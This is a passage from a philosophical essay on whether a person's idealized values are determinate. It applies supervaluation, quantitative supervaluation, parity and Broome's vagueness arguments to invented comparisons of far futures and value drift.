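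The natural reply is that humans share far more than the argument allows, since they have similar bodies and brains and learn their values in broadly similar ways. Carlsmith grants the similarities but says nobody has shown that they are enough for convergence. He calls the hypothesis that most people would converge on reflection strong, convenient and still undefended. He also cites a point from Katja Grace that supports the reply. A picture of a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Likewise, people who learn human values in the usual way might differ only in ways that do little damage.

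An example shows why the kind of difference matters. Suppose Ines divides 100 units of resources between friendship and discovery in whatever way is best by her own values. Tomas gives friendship a weight of 0.4 and discovery 0.6. The table shows the value of her choice by his standards, as a share of the highest possible value. In the first row, each of them multiplies the amount of each good by its weight and adds the results. In the second, each raises the amount of each good to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a future that lacks a good they care about is worth nothing.

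| How they combine the goods | Ines's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 | Ines cares only about friendship |
|---|---|---|
| By adding | 67% | 67% |
| By multiplying | 92% | 0% |

If Ines and Tomas both need both goods and merely weigh them differently, her ideal future is nearly as good for him as his own. If she lacks one of his values altogether, her ideal future can be worthless to him. An aversion to boredom and a desire for contact with reality are values that someone might lack, and people seem to differ about at least the second. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, 13% of philosophers said they would enter an "experience machine", which provides a wonderful but illusory life, and 77% said they wouldn't. The question concerns one's own life rather than the far future, but the answers are some evidence that some people lack values that others hold.

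Another reply is that most people want others to get some of what they want. If Ines wants Tomas to have the life he would choose, then pursuing her values hard also means pursuing some of his. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that after long reflection both may have changed so much that this concern doesn't last. Expecting it to last may be like a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. This is a good reason not to rely on it, but some childhood friendships do last, and concern for other people is among the more widespread human values.

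### From many people to one

Even if people's idealized values would differ widely, each person's might be definite. Suppose researchers could learn what a thousand people would think of the patterns after ideal reflection, and found that 500 would admire them and 500 would despise them. This could be because half were bound to admire them and half to despise them, whatever order they learned things in. Or it could be because each person had an even chance of either conclusion, depending on which arguments they met first. Only in the second case would anyone's verdict be indeterminate.

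To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to run each person's reflection twice from the same starting point. The two runs would always agree in the first case and only half the time in the second. No survey does this. The closest data come from philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, but their later opinions grew out of their earlier ones. Someone who still accepts consequentialism after eleven years might have come to accept it whatever route their reflection took, or might have come to rely on it because they happened to defend it first.

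How strongly moral differences between people support indeterminacy depends on what causes them. Differences between Australia and Pakistan are weak evidence because they come largely from upbringing, and Ines's upbringing is already fixed. What she would value if she had been born in Lahore isn't an admissible answer to what she values now. Differences between philosophers with similar training are somewhat better evidence, since they may depend more on which teachers and arguments each philosopher encountered, and when. Those influences could also vary between two careful runs of Ines's reflection. Some of the difference between philosophers is probably due to temperament, though nobody knows how much.

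Convergence would be more informative. If people as different as Australians and Pakistanis reached the same values however they reflected, one person would be very unlikely to reach widely different values by reflecting in different ways. The surveys offer no good evidence of such convergence.

Parts of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument apply directly to a single person. Their random walkers all start from the same point, so they could represent several runs of Ines's reflection as easily as several different people. Carlsmith finds that any method of reflection involves choices, which Forethought's essay also lists, and these could vary between methods even if Ines's starting point never changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points and by different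 methods. If the simulations were accurate, they would be the missing experiment, and Ines could count how many of her possible selves admire the patterns.

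## Verdicts on which every admissible idealization agrees

Suppose such simulations exist, and Ines learns that some of her possible selves admire the patterns and others despise them. She still has no verdict on the patterns, but she may also learn that all of these selves would rather the descendants tend their patterns than suffer endless torture. She can then reasonably say that her idealized values favour the first future over the second, even if none of the selves is the correct one. This reasoning comes from philosophers' work on vague words.

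### How a vague word can give definite answers

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) treats a vague word as one whose meaning is incomplete. The meaning of "bald" settles that Yul Brynner is bald and that Mick Jagger isn't, but it leaves open whether Herbert, who has lost some of his hair, is bald. Fine considers all the ways of completing the meaning. A *sharpening* of "bald" makes the word completely precise, for example by drawing the line at 1,000 hairs or at 10,000. It is *admissible* if it fits what the word already means, so every admissible sharpening counts Brynner as bald and Jagger as not bald.

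*Supervaluation* is the rule that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening (way of making its vague terms precise), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". If Herbert has 3,000 hairs, "Herbert is bald" is false when "bald" means having fewer than 1,000 hairs and true when it means having fewer than 10,000, so if both sharpenings are admissible, the sentence is neither true nor false.

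The rule also preserves connections between borderline cases. Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", but wherever we draw the line, if he is bald, then so is a man with fewer hairs. In another of Fine's examples, a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false on every sharpening, because any line that makes the blob red stops it from being pink, but "The blob is pink and small" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. A method that labels each simple sentence true, false or indefinite, and works out longer sentences from those labels alone, has to give both sentences the same label, since each joins two indefinite parts.

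Supervaluation also offers an answer to an ancient paradox. A man with no hair is bald, and adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, so it seems to follow, hair by hair, that a man with a million hairs is bald. But on every sharpening, some hair does make the difference, so it is false that one hair never does. Nobody can point to that hair, because it varies from one sharpening to another.

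### From sharpenings to idealizations

Moral words seem to have borderline cases too. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, discusses Miriam Schoenfield's example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds. On one theory of such cases, the way we use "wrong" doesn't settle which of many precise meanings it has. How different values combine may also be unsettled. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines a choice between giving to a homeless charity and an arts charity. Following the philosopher John Broome, he thinks there is no fact about how much extra art would make up for one more night of someone sleeping rough.

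For Ines, admissible idealizations take the place of admissible sharpenings. Let *I* be the set of idealizations that nothing about her or the world rules out. Each idealization *i* in *I* ends in a ranking of futures, and *x* >ᵢ *y* means that *x* is above *y* in that ranking. Then, relative to Ines:

- *x* is determinately better than *y* if *x* >ᵢ *y* for every *i* in *I*.
- *x* is determinately not better than *y* if *x* >ᵢ *y* for no *i* in *I*.
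- Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether *x* is better than *y*.

The *shared core* of her idealized values is the set of verdicts on which all the admissible idealizations agree. Mathematically, it is the intersection of their rankings. The shared core can't contain cycles as long as each ranking is consistent, because if every ranking puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, every ranking also puts *x* above *z*. But it can leave some pairs of futures unordered, which makes it a *partial ordering*.

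The economist Amartya Sen proposed the same construction for inequality in 1973. Economists have several measures of inequality, which can disagree about which of two income distributions is more unequal. Sen counted one distribution as more unequal only if it is more unequal on every relevant measure. According to Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, a small change would turn his theory into supervaluation. Where the measures disagree, it is false on Sen's approach that either distribution is more unequal, while on the supervaluationist approach it is neither true nor false. Both approaches still rank the same pairs.

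### Five invented futures

In this invented example, Ines has three admissible idealizations. She values pleasure at the endpoint of the first, human relationships at the endpoint of the second and discovery at the endpoint of the third. The table scores five futures by her values at each endpoint.

| Future | Pleasure | Human relationships | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: preserved human flourishing | 40 | 100 | 50 |
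| Q: joyful alien descendants | 70 | 40 | 100 |
| R: uniform bliss | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| S: competing replicators without experience | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| T: widespread suffering | −100 | −80 | −50 |

T has the lowest score in every column, so it is determinately worse than each of the others. S scores below P and Q in every column, so it is determinately worse than both. These verdicts cover six of the ten possible pairs. For each of the other four pairs, the next table shows which future is better by each endpoint.

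| Pair | Pleasure | Human relationships | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Q | P | Q |
| P and R | R | P | P |
| Q and R | R | Q | Q |
| R and S | R | R | S |

P, Q and R therefore have no order among themselves, and neither do R and S. Ines can say that a future of joyful aliens is better than one of unconscious replicators without deciding how much pleasure matters compared with discovery. She can't say whether the aliens are better or worse than preserved humanity. She also can't say that uniform bliss is better than the replicators, because the replicators discover a little more. Williams says philosophers have reached no consensus on what she should do about such pairs.

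Only the order of the numbers within each column matters. Multiplying every discovery score by a thousand would change nothing, because supervaluation doesn't compare numbers across columns. If Ines added up the rows instead, Q would come first with 210 points and P second with 190. But if the discovery scores were halved, which would keep their order, P would win by 165 to 160. To add the scores, Ines would have to know how much pleasure is worth a given amount of discovery, which her endpoints don't determine.

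She also has to take each endpoint's ranking as a whole. R is better than Q by pleasure, Q is better than P by discovery, and P is better than R by human relationships, so if she accepted one of these verdicts from each endpoint, her ranking would be circular. Similarly, the blob can be pink on one sharpening and red on another, but it can't be both on any one sharpening.

### A best future that no one can name

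Some of the rule's results are strange, because most people expect a statement of the form "A or B" to be true only if A is true or B is true. By each endpoint, the best of the five futures is P, Q or R, so it is determinately true that one of these three is the best. But R is best only by pleasure, P only by human relationships and Q only by discovery, so none of them is determinately the best. Similarly, "P is better than Q or it is not" is true by every endpoint, though neither half is.

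Fine replies that this expectation confuses truth on one sharpening with truth on all of them. On any single sharpening, a true "or" sentence has a true part. The puzzle arises only when "true" means true on every sharpening. His analogy is the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank", said when John went to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means, but neither "John went to the bank" nor "John didn't go to the bank" is true on both meanings.

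The reply is convincing for "bank" and "bald", because there the facts are settled and only the words are vague. Fine allows that things may be different when the world itself is vague. Someone who presses a hand against their eyes and "sees stars" might say "I see many stars". Fine thinks "I see many stars or I don't" should hold if this is a vague report of a precise experience, but should fail if it is a precise report of an indefinite experience. Ines's case looks more like the second. Even if "better" meant exactly "higher in Ines's idealized values", it would still be unsettled whether P is better than Q, because the values themselves are unsettled. So she has less reason than Fine does to insist that one of the three futures must be the best, and it would be a mistake for her to spend a thousand years trying to find out which. The six agreed verdicts are unaffected, because none of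 them has the form "A or B".

*Expressivists*, who think that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval, face a different difficulty. Many of them hold that calling a sentence true adds nothing to it. Suppose that "Q is better than P" is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, Q is not better than P. But if Q is not better than P, the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition. As Gamester notes, the same problem arises for any theory that combines this view of truth with sentences that are neither true nor false, unless it gives up much of ordinary logic.

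Gamester suggests that expressivists think of an indeterminate moral question as one that inquiry can't resolve. This fits Ines's situation fairly well. Her admissible idealizations are the most thorough inquiries she could make, and they still lead to different verdicts on P and Q. She can also state the result without the word "true", by saying that Q is neither determinately better than P nor determinately not better.

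Some philosophers prefer alternatives to supervaluation. *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* develops one that allows language to be indeterminate but keeps the classical concept of truth. Fine himself later proposed a new approach in *The possibility of vagueness* (2017).

### What makes an idealization admissible

Anyone who applies the rule must first decide which idealizations are admissible. Fine officially leaves "admissible" undefined. This does little harm with "bald", because people who know the word mostly agree about which sharpenings are silly, and someone who drew the line so that Jagger counted as bald would be misusing English. But we have no shared practice of idealizing people that could settle which idealizations of Ines are silly.

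Supervaluation makes the problem smaller, because Ines no longer has to find the one correct procedure. She can admit both solitary study and debate among copies, and she needs a reason only when she wants to exclude something. She can easily exclude an idealization that would leave her believing a robot puppy was conscious, because idealization is supposed to inform her. The novel that turns altruists into egoists is harder to exclude, because only her present attitudes seem to count against it. If she admits it, the shared core loses every verdict that an egoist would reject.

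Ines might hope that general standards such as simplicity and elegance would shorten the list. Horne (2022) examines this hope in *Too many cooks*. He defines a person's ideal selves as the versions of her that have full information and reason without error. If elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, every ideal self already has it, so it can't be used to choose between them. If it isn't, someone who thinks a person's own attitudes create value has no obvious right to appeal to it.

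Admissibility also seems to be vague. A debate among well-rested copies of Ines is admissible, and a debate among copies who haven't slept for nine nights probably isn't, but no particular hour of lost sleep marks the change. Suppose that copies who have stayed awake for four nights, a borderline case, come to rank the replicators in S above the humans in P. If their debate is admissible, it is indeterminate whether P is better than S, and if it isn't, P is determinately better. Because the case is borderline, it is indeterminate which of these holds.

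"Bald" has the same feature. Fine imagines James, who has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert and may be a borderline case of a borderline case. To deal with him, Fine replaces the single set of admissible sharpenings with several admissible sets, then several admissible collections of those sets, and so on. This describes the situation accurately but gives no rule for where to stop. In practice, Ines could define the admissible idealizations strictly, then generously, and see which verdicts stay the same. If even the sleepless copies hate suffering, admitting them doesn't change the verdict on T.

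### One eccentric idealization

Admitting even one more idealization can remove verdicts from the shared core, but it can never add any. Suppose Ines has a fourth endpoint, on which only avoiding suffering matters. The replicators in S have no experiences, so they never suffer. If P and Q contain even a little suffering, S is better than both on this endpoint. Ines then loses her verdicts on S and keeps only the four on T.

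Even the oddest idealizations may be hard to exclude. Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness and good relationships and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. One of her ideal selves is a conservationist and another is a marine biologist. But she might also be happy as an eco-terrorist who enjoys planning attacks on power stations, has close friends among the other attackers and finds great meaning in the work. Horne notes that people who believe in objective reasons against killing can rule this self out. Those who think value comes only from a person's own attitudes can't appeal to such reasons, and the eco-terrorist's attitudes may be as coherent as the conservationist's. If the eco-terrorist counts, Greenie's idealized values don't even determine that a future without such attacks is better.

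The natural defence is that the eco-terrorist is too unlike the actual Greenie. Horne objects that we could measure likeness by how many of her present values a self keeps, or by how strongly or how long she held them, and these measures may give different results. He also argues that being close to the actual Greenie gives a self no special authority, because we idealize to correct for the actual person's mistakes. In his view each ideal self is equally her, only better informed and free of errors.

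These objections are stronger against the claim that one ideal self is the closest to the person than against a loose limit on how far an ideal self may be from her. English speakers agree that Jagger isn't bald without agreeing on where best to draw the line, and Greenie could likewise refuse to count a self that shares almost nothing with her. Horne can't assume that such a self has an equal claim, because whether it is a version of her at all is part of the dispute. But a loose limit may not exclude the eco-terrorist, who keeps most of Greenie's desires but satisfies them in a horrifying way.

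### Measuring how much support a verdict has

Supervaluation treats a verdict on which all but one of a million idealizations agree in the same way as a verdict on which they are evenly split, because both are indeterminate. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, describe a version that distinguishes them. They give each sharpening a weight for how admissible it is, with the weights adding up to 1. The degree to which a sentence is true is the total weight of the sharpenings on which it is true:

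degree(*A*) = Σ *w*(*e*), summed over every sharpening *e* on which *A* is true.

A sentence with degree 1 is true on every sharpening that has any weight, and a sentence with degree 0 is false on all of them. The original rule treats all sentences in between alike, but the new version can reflect the obvious difference between calling a 1.90-metre man "tall" and calling a 1.75-metre man "tall", even if neither claim is true on every sharpening.

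In Ines's case, suppose the endpoint that cares only about suffering has a weight of 4% and the other three have 32% each. "P is better than S" then has a degree of 96%, since only the fourth endpoint opposes it. "R is better than Q" has a degree of 36%, because only the pleasure endpoint and the fourth endpoint favor R, assuming that uniform bliss contains no suffering. A doubtful idealization now lowers a verdict's support in proportion to its weight instead of removing the verdict. The same method can handle a debate among sleepy copies by giving it less weight the longer they have been awake. Iacona and Iaquinto concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem of vague admissibility, because exact weights don't match our inexact idea of what is admissible.

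The degrees follow the rules of probability. When someone is drifting off to sleep, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" may each have degree one half, but "he is awake and he is asleep" has degree zero, because no sharpening makes both true. On some other theories, "A and B" has the lower of the degrees of its two parts, which here would be one half.

Suppose each of the original three endpoints has a weight of one third. According to the table of unranked pairs, the claims that Q is better than P, that P is better than R and that R is better than S then each have a degree of two thirds. But the ranking that combines them, Q, P, R, S, has a degree of zero, because the first two claims are both true only by discovery, and by discovery the third is false. Iacona and Iaquinto make a similar point about a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Each ticket holder is very likely to lose, but it would be wrong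 to conclude that nobody will win.

The main difficulty is finding the weights. For "bald", the number of hairs provides a scale, and researchers could ask many speakers where they would draw the line. For idealizations, the simplest approach is to weight them equally, as Williams has done for sharpenings, but the result then depends on how we count them. Suppose we notice that the pleasure endpoint is really two, one that values intense joy and one that values calm contentment, and that both rank the five futures in the same order. The degree of "R is better than Q" rises from one third with three equally weighted endpoints to one half with four, though nothing about Ines or the futures has changed.

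We also cannot give equal weights to infinitely many idealizations. The total would be infinite if the weights were positive and zero if they were zero. So if Ines has infinitely many admissible idealizations in Iacona and Iaquinto's model, some must count for more than others, and we need a reason for choosing which.

A smooth scale doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Ines's idealizations differ only in how long she reflects, from one year to a million. She ranks P above R if she reflects for less than 10,000 years, and R above P if she reflects for longer. If we spread the weight evenly over the years, "P is better than R" has a degree of about 1%. If we give equal weight to each tenfold increase in time, the degree is about 67%, because four of the six tenfold increases come before 10,000 years. Both methods are reasonable, and neither Ines's attitudes nor the facts about reflection seem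 to favour one of them.

If Ines had settled on a procedure and only the order of ten arguments remained open, she could take the natural approach of running every order and counting each once. She would learn how much her verdicts depend on order within that procedure, but not how much weight the procedure itself should have. Running billions of simulations wouldn't settle that weight either, since the share of simulated selves who admire the patterns depends on which simulations someone chose to run.

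Iacona and Iaquinto also describe using the weights to measure how reasonable it is to accept a sentence. Ines could then use weights to express her uncertainty about which idealizations are admissible. She might be 90% sure, for example, that the egoist novel is a form of brainwashing. This is less ambitious than measuring how much of her idealized values supports a verdict, and it may be easier to defend. But a figure of 60% could then mean either that she doesn't know which idealizations count, or that she knows which ones count and they disagree. Only the first would give her a reason to investigate further.

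A more cautious method is to accept a range of weights. If Ines is sure only that each of her three original endpoints deserves at least 20%, then the degree of "Q is better than P" lies somewhere between 40% and 80%, so she can't tell whether it is more than half. Narrower limits on the weights would give a narrower range, but she would need a reason for them. If she accepts every set of positive weights, the only comparisons whose degree never changes are those on which all her endpoints agree, and this returns her to the original partial ordering.

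## Whether unranked futures are incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked

In the five-futures example, supervaluation gives Ines no verdict between P, the future of preserved human flourishing, and Q, the future of joyful alien descendants. P scores 40 for pleasure, 100 for human relationships and 50 for discovery, while Q scores 70, 40 and 100. The lack of a verdict does not mean that the two are equally good. If they were, any small advantage would settle the matter, just as a balcony would settle the choice between two equally good flats.

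### Why P and Q are not equally good

Suppose the people of P eliminate a painful disease, which adds 5 points to P's score by every endpoint. The new future, P+, scores 45, 105 and 55, so it is better than P. But Q still scores higher than P+ on pleasure and discovery, so P+ is not better than Q. If P and Q were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than Q, just as anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than the other. So P and Q are not equally good.

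This is the *small-improvement argument*. Andersson and Herlitz, in the 2022 essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, consider it the most influential argument that two things can be neither equal nor ordered. Their example compares a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul. A slightly better meal on the flight to Reykjavik wouldn't make Iceland the better holiday. The philosopher Joseph Raz turned the same idea into a test in 1986. Two options are not equally good if neither is better than the other and something could be better than one of them without being better than the other.

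A large enough change does settle the comparison between P and Q:

| Points added to P by every endpoint | Endpoints by which it is then better than Q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −70 | None | Worse than Q |
| −20 | Human relationships | Unranked |
| 0 | Human relationships | Unranked |
| 5 | Human relationships | Unranked |
| 40 | Human relationships and pleasure | Unranked |
| 60 | All three | Better than Q |

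The scores still can't be compared across endpoints, so "5 points" may be a larger improvement according to one endpoint than according to another. The argument requires only that P+ is better than P according to every endpoint.

Some philosophers think that in every such case one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. That may be true of careers or holidays, but Ines already knows how P and Q compare by every endpoint. She could only discover which endpoint is correct, and by assumption there is no fact about that.

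### Incomparability and a fourth relation

Raz calls two things *incomparable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. On his reading, once Ines knows that none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between P and Q, she has nothing more to learn about how they compare.

Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that Raz reaches his conclusion too quickly. She imagines someone who recognizes only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. We can see that this person has overlooked a relation only because our idea of comparing things is broader than any particular list of relations. Chang suggests that two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they *are* related. "Better than", "worse than" and "equally good" are positive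 in this sense, but "not worse than" isn't. She proposes *parity* as a fourth positive relation. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's edited volume, she describes two careers that are on a par as different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of goodness.

Her *chaining argument* for parity begins with Mozart and Michelangelo. Assume that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the steps, using Chang's figure of Talentlessi, a dreadful sculptor:

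1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is much more creative.
2. A series of imaginary sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each is slightly better than the last in a single respect.
3. One small difference in a single respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before.
4. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

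Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

The third step resembles the claim that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not bald. Chang recognized the danger and argued that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson replies that Mozart and Michelangelo may be plainly incomparable while the expression "comparable with Mozart" is vague. The third step would then seem compelling for the same reason as the claim about one hair, and would be just as unreliable. If "comparable with Mozart" instead has a sharp boundary, the third step denies that the boundary exists, so Chang would have to defend that step separately and the rest of the argument would add nothing. Elson concludes that the chaining argument can't establish parity, but he doesn't claim to have shown that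 parity is impossible.

Ines's futures give another reason to doubt the third step. Imagine a human future with the same pleasure and discovery as P but only 30 points for relationships. It is worse than Q by every endpoint. If we raise the relationships score one point at a time, we reach P after 70 increases, but we can no longer say that Q is better once the score passes 40. That verdict required all three endpoints to agree, and one small increase changed the answer by one of them. Chang could say that the futures remain comparable after that increase because they are now on a par. She may be right, but the small size of the increase is no longer a reason to believe it.

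### Broome's case for vagueness

In 1997 the philosopher John Broome proposed that cases like this are vague. Piggins and Salles explain his reasoning with his example comparing Stonehenge to a series of churches, ranging from a plain village chapel to St Peter's in Rome. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and the chapel is less impressive. For some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral, neither description seems right. Under what Broome calls *hard* indeterminacy, it is false that such a church is more impressive than Stonehenge and also false that Stonehenge is more impressive. Under *soft* indeterminacy, each claim is neither true nor false.

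It seems unlikely that there is an exact point in the row at which churches stop being more impressive than Stonehenge. So the middle zone should have a blurred upper edge, where "this church is more impressive than Stonehenge" is neither true nor false. Broome argues that a hard zone can't have such an edge, because of what he calls the *collapsing principle*:

Whenever "*y* is better than *x*" is false but "*x* is better than *y*" isn't, *x* really is better than *y*.

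If the zone is hard, then for a church on its blurred upper edge, it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive, but not false that the church is more impressive. By the principle, the church is then more impressive, so it is not on a blurred edge. Broome concludes that if the edges are blurred, the whole zone must be soft, and being in it is just a matter of vagueness.

The principle is attractive because the church seems to have an advantage that Stonehenge lacks. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's Argument against Value Incomparability*, nevertheless found it dubious, and Elson (2014), in *Borderline cases and the collapsing principle*, offered a counterexample that Broome now accepts. Elson prefers to holiday in large countries, but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination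 for him than France, and it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. But applied to France and China, it also implies that France is definitely not large.

Let Q* be the same as Q, except that the aliens make one more discovery, which raises the discovery score from 100 to 105. By Ines's pleasure and relationships endpoints, Q* and Q are exactly equal, but by the discovery endpoint Q* is better. So it is false that Q is better, but not false that Q* is better. The collapsing principle therefore makes Q* determinately better. The supervaluation rule doesn't, because it requires Q* to be better by every endpoint. Ines has to give up either the principle or the rule. It would be reasonable to amend the rule, because a change that is better by one endpoint and worse by none looks like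 a plain improvement. The amendment matters only where some endpoints rank two futures as equal, so it doesn't affect the comparison of P and Q.

Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, considered a weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that *x* is at least as good as *y*. Elson's example doesn't refute it, and it still rules out hard indeterminacy. Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. In Ines's case, however, the principle follows from the setup. If each endpoint ranks every pair of futures and none ranks *y* above *x*, then each ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

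The important assumption is that each endpoint ranks every pair. The invented table guarantees this because each endpoint gives each future a single number, but a real endpoint might include several values that don't combine into one score. Even after a thousand years of reflection, a version of Ines who cared about both friendship and knowledge might find some futures unrankable. If all her endpoints left a pair unranked, it would be true on every admissible idealization that neither future is better, and the indeterminacy would be hard. The indeterminacy between P and Q is soft, but it could be hard for other pairs.

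In a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, Broome relies more on a different argument. As we move up through the middle zone, the options seem to come gradually closer to being better than the option we are comparing them with. Vagueness explains this, because an option higher in the zone counts as better on more ways of making "better" precise. If the zone is hard, it is false that any option in it is better and false that any is worse, so they all seem to have the same standing. Ines's table fits the gradual pattern, since P is better than Q according to one endpoint, and P with 40 extra points is better according to two. This is evidence for vagueness, but it isn't decisive, because Broome grants that the gradual change could have another explanation. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson also defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain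 most of the puzzling features of these cases.

Chang replies that an arbitrary decision can settle a vague question but not a hard comparison. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and that settles the question. A teacher who can't tell which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful might simply declare that Timmy's is, but how the paintings compare would still be an open question.

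This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that Ines's difficulty is about the word "better". But her endpoints differ in what she values. If she simply announced that the discovery endpoint was the one that counted, she would set aside relationships, which she also cares about, so she would still wonder whether she had chosen well. A vagueness view that locates the indeterminacy in her values can therefore accept Chang's observation about the paintings.

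### Parity as permitted disagreement

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness leaves no room for other explanations. He starts from the idea that something is good if it is fitting to favour it. One thing is then better than another if reason *requires* us to prefer it. Two things are on a par if reason *permits* us to prefer either one. In his model, as Piggins and Salles describe it, there is a set of permissible preference rankings, and the relation between two things depends on what these rankings have in common:

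- *x* is better than *y* if every permissible ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- *x* and *y* are on a par if one permissible ranking puts *x* above *y* and another puts *y* above *x*.
- *x* and *y* are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves them unranked.

Other combinations are possible, for example if some rankings have gaps and others don't. Andersson and Herlitz count as many as 15 relations.

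This account suits Ines well, because her endpoints already supply a set of rankings. P and Q are on a par because equally careful reflection could lead her to rank either one first. She doesn't need the chaining argument, since parity here is only a name for this kind of disagreement among her rankings. The model can also include vagueness, because it may be borderline which rankings are permissible, just as it was borderline whether a debate among sleepless copies of Ines was an admissible idealization. P and Q are then unranked because they are on a par, but vagueness can make it unclear whether two futures are on a par at all.

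However, Rabinowicz's definition also puts uniform bliss (R) and the unconscious replicators (S) on a par, because R is better by pleasure and relationships and S is better by discovery. Chang's term suggests that things on a par are close in value, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, and few people would think it true of R and S. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity is a relation in its own right, and that we can't represent it by giving each thing a range of values instead of a single value.

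Treating every endpoint as *permissible* for Ines is also a further step. Even if nothing rules out an idealization, it doesn't follow that she is now entitled to prefer whatever it would lead her to prefer. Greenie's eco-terrorist self, for instance, may be admissible because nothing excludes it, but most people would hesitate to call it rationally permissible for Greenie to want the attacks.

### Gains and losses that make no difference

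Since P and Q are unranked, Ines can make P much worse without making it determinately worse than Q. If P loses 20 points by every endpoint, it scores 20, 80 and 30, but it is still better than Q by relationships, with 80 points to 40.

Broome discusses the same effect in *Weighing Lives* (2004), a book about how to value changes in population. Many people believe that adding a person to the world is neutral, provided that the person's life is reasonably good. But a world with an extra person whose well-being is 2 is better than the same world with that person at 1, so if both additions are neutral, "neutral" can't mean "equally good". It has to mean that the larger world is unranked against the original. A simple example, along the lines of Broome's, shows what follows:

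| World | Ada's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Ben doesn't exist |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, because it has more total well-being and shares it equally. If C were worse than A, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But B differs from A only by a neutral addition, so it isn't worse than A, and therefore neither is C. Yet Ada has lost a third of her well-being, and the only other change was to add Ben, which is neutral if anything in the range is. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because a neutral addition has cancelled out a loss.

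Swallowing could matter a great deal for far futures. Someone who improved the human future by 40 points according to every endpoint would still not have made it determinately better than the drifted one. A person who moved between unranked futures in stages could also end up with a clearly worse future than the one they started with, which is a problem for anyone who must make a sequence of choices.

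Larger futures give the endpoints more to disagree about, but how this can affect swallowing depends on whether the difference between the civilizations is the same on every world. Q is ahead of P by 50 points on discovery, so an improvement to P must exceed 50 to make it better than Q. The table below supposes that both civilizations spread to many worlds. The first row assumes that Q is ahead by 50 on every world. The second assumes that one of them is ahead by 50 on each world but that which one varies at random, so the leads largely cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of worlds. The last row shows the effect of adding 5 points to P on every world.

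| | 1 world | 100 worlds | 10,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, same difference everywhere | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Typical gap, random differences | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Gain of 5 on every world | 5 | 500 | 50,000 |

If the difference is the same on every world, the gap is always ten times the gain, so the number of worlds doesn't affect whether a gain on every world is enough. Adding 60 points only once would settle the comparison for a single world but not for a hundred. If the differences are random, a small improvement on every world eventually exceeds the gap as the number of worlds grows, so larger futures are easier to rank.

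Drifted futures are probably closer to the first row. If selection has spread one set of values through a civilization, its worlds will tend to lack the same things. Broome also conjectured that the middle zone is wider when the things we compare are less alike, as with Stonehenge and a cathedral, and joyful aliens differ from humans more than those two differ from each other. So the improvements people can make today, which are mostly one-off gains on a single world, may often be too small to decide whether a vast human future is better than a vast alien one. Two futures that share most of their worlds are easier to compare, because only the part that differs contributes to the gap. Scale alone never changes a ranking that holds by every endpoint, so if T is worse than P by every endpoint, a thousand copies of T are worse than a thousand copies of P.

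### What depends on the choice of reading

If the ranking of P and Q is vague, it is true that one of them is better, though there is no fact about which. If they are incomparable or on a par, neither is better. Ines might feel that the question of which is better has two possible answers in the first case and rests on a mistake in the second, but more reflection would not give her the answer in either case.

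The choice among these three readings affects what she can say about value drift. Suppose that a civilization heading for P ends up at Q. If the two are incomparable, she can say only that the change was neither a gain nor a loss, nor a move between equals. If they are on a par in Chang's sense, she can add that the descendants have a future in the same class as the human one, which is some comfort. If the ranking is vague, she can report that her endpoints favour Q two to one, although she would still need a reason for giving them equal weight.

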